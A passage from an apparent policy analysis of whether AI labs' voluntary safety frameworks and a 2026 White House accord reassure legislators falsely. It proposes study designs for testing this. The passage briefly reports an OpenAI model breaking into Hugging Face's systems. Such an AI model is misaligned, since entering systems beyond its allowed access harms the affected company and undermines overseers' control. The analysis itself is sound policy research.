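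Critics can point to this case because a voluntary scheme got in the way of a law, but it does not show that false assurance was to blame. For that, we would need evidence that officials made the scheme voluntary because they trusted the labs' own testing. The scheme came from the White House rather than from a company's safety work, the administration had opposed much AI regulation from the start, and Semafor's reporters already doubted that Congress would reach a deal in a crowded year.

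On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The false-assurance account would not predict this, because Anthropic publishes more about safety than most of its rivals. If such work made officials complacent, its models should have been among the last they restricted. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had in practice created a licensing system.

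The withdrawal is only one case, and officials may have had reasons unrelated to Anthropic's safety work, such as national security or their public dispute with the company. But it shows that the executive branch can act quickly against a lab with a strong reputation for safety. Officials who know a lab well may also be harder to reassure than legislators who know it mainly from headlines.

In August, the administration said it had finished the access framework but did not publish it, so the public learned little about what the government now expected. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, and that five Democratic senators had written to ask for details of the government's approach to overseeing frontier AI. Companies could weaken a secret document through ordinary lobbying, without anyone having false assurance. But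 secrecy could also create false assurance later, because voters who hear that the government checks new models and cannot find out how may assume that the checks are stricter than they are.

### The September accord

Congress had been struggling with AI legislation for months when the White House reached an accord with the labs. On 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, and Duball (2026) described unresolved disagreements between and within the parties. The break-in at Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's models then gave legislators a new reason to act. The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* connected the break-in to congressional interest in a way to switch off dangerous AI.

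Events moved quickly in September:

- On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators differed over how far a safety bill should go.
- On 15 September, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.
- On the morning of 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.
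- Later that day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump.
- By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked a separate AI safety bill, and its sponsor, Senator Mark Warner, had promised to keep pushing it, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Congress passed no law after companies signed the accord, but the accord may not be the reason. The Senate talks had stalled before the signing, and senators had been arguing about the strength of the bill for weeks. They may have known that an accord was coming, and some may have relaxed in advance. But with an election approaching and few working days left, the talks could easily have failed without the accord.

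The accord could still have reduced the pressure to revive them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight, which resemble what a law might require. House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with the executives at the White House that day but promised no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The critics would have strong evidence if Johnson had wanted a bill before the accord and cited the accord as a reason for dropping it, but his appearance with the executives does not show that.

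Ideology can produce the same result. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says Senator Ted Cruz opposed even light rules on testing and official guidance on best practice, which he took to imply that AI engineers couldn't build the technology responsibly on their own. His apparent trust in the engineers doesn't count toward the deduction if it comes from a general dislike of regulation and not from a framework or test report.

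The view that voluntary commitments serve as a template for binding rules may yet gain support. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the signing about the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended. Some companies want their commitments to reassure people. Whether they deserve that confidence depends on the results of the controls and audits.

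### The December and January deadlines

The September accord had no dates. In early December, the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check how safe its models are |
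| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

The promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline before an auditor had examined any model. King and Lenox found the same weakness in Responsible Care, which prescribed actions without setting targets for results. The controls may be excellent, but on 1 January outsiders will know only that the companies have set up teams, signed contracts and published plans.

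The risk of false assurance may therefore be highest in the months after the deadlines, when legislators hear that every signatory has an auditor but have no findings to read. The accord also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers, and legislators who overlook this are likely to be the most reassured.

To prevent this, officials could ask each company, when it hires an auditor, to publish the scope of the audit and a deadline for reporting the results. They could also say in advance what they will do if a company misses its deadline. The German government threatened a tax when talks with industry slowed, and got a declaration within months. A similar threat might be more effective with the AI companies than a voluntary timetable alone.

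Regulators can also investigate misleading claims directly. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. That inquiry did not concern catastrophic risk. Outsiders would learn much more about how far to trust a lab's published work from an inquiry that compared the lab's claims about dangerous capabilities with the lab's internal test results.

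### Coding the reasons that officials give

Researchers could look for false assurance in what officials say. They would collect congressional and state hearings on AI, governors' signing and veto messages, and comments to regulators, starting in 2022, before the first safety framework. For each statement for or against a particular binding rule, two people who didn't know the purpose of the study would independently record the reason given:

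| Reason | Example | Where it belongs in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety work makes the rule unnecessary | The labs already test for this | Deduction, if the speaker overrates the work |
| Company safety work makes the rule practical | The labs already do this, so a law would cost little | Credit |
| Company safety work is inadequate | A lab has dropped its promise to pause | Neither |
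| Trust in companies for other reasons | Engineers know best | Neither |
| Something else | China, cost, states' powers, lack of evidence | Neither |

The coders would also compare each official's description of a company's work with the framework in force when the official spoke. For example, it is correct to say that labs test whether their models can help with biological weapons, but since February 2026 it has been wrong to say that Anthropic has promised to pause regardless of its rivals. The coders should record whose work the official is describing. Otherwise, when they search for "false sense of security", they would count Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as criticism of AI companies.

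Suppose the researchers find 400 statements against strict rules, of which 60 cite company safety work, and 24 of those overrate it. False assurance would then appear in 6% of the statements, with a margin of error of about 2 points if the statements were independent. But some of the officials who overrated the work may have opposed similar rules before any framework existed. If that were true for 18 of the 24 statements, frameworks could have changed the speaker's position in only 6 cases, or 1.5% of all the statements.

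Officials don't always give their real reasons. A senator who opposes a bill because a donor dislikes it may praise the labs' safety teams instead, since that sounds more respectable, and this would make false assurance look more common than it is. Another senator may be privately reassured by the safety teams but talk only about China, which would hide a real case. Researchers could use state public-records laws to request emails between state legislators, their staff and lobbyists, and check whether the same reasons appear in private.

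### Comparing legislation before and after

A second study would measure activity on AI bills, rather than officials' statements, for 90 days before and after companies publish frameworks, weaken them, or suffer incidents that contradict them. Researchers would count new bills, sponsors and committee votes, and separate strict bills from those that would only make existing frameworks compulsory. AI bills on subjects that frameworks don't cover, such as faked images, would serve as a comparison, because a busy legislature or a surge of interest in AI should affect them too.

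If false assurance is strong, activity on strict bills should fall after a company publishes a framework and recover after news that it has weakened one. If frameworks serve mainly as templates, bills that copy them should increase while strict bills stay about the same. The silent revisions that Zhu documented would provide a check, because legislators can't respond to a change they haven't heard about. If activity rises as much after silent weakenings as after widely reported ones, something else is causing the rise.

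Incidents are harder to interpret, because a model that breaks into another company's systems would alarm people whatever its maker had promised. The researchers should compare incidents that contradict a specific safety claim with equally serious ones that don't. If false assurance had been holding legislators back, the incidents that contradict a claim should lead to more new legislative activity.

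The researchers would learn very little from one event. Suppose legislators introduce 12 strict bills in the 90 days before a framework appears and 9 in the 90 days after, while other AI bills rise from 40 to 44. Without the framework, we would expect 12 × 44 ÷ 40 = 13.2 strict bills in the second period, so the shortfall is about 32%. But with such small numbers, the data would be consistent with anything from a fall of 74% to a rise of 79%. If the researchers combined twelve independent events with the same pattern, the range would narrow to a fall of between 10% and 48%.

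The timing of a framework could also mislead the researchers. German industry published its declaration when the threat of a tax was at its height, and AI companies may likewise publish frameworks when a strict bill looks likely to pass. Legislative activity would then tend to fall afterwards even if the framework had reassured no one. To avoid this, the researchers should give most weight to frameworks whose timing did not depend on a particular bill. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before another summit in Paris the following February. Several did so close to that deadline, regardless of what state legislatures and Congress were debating.
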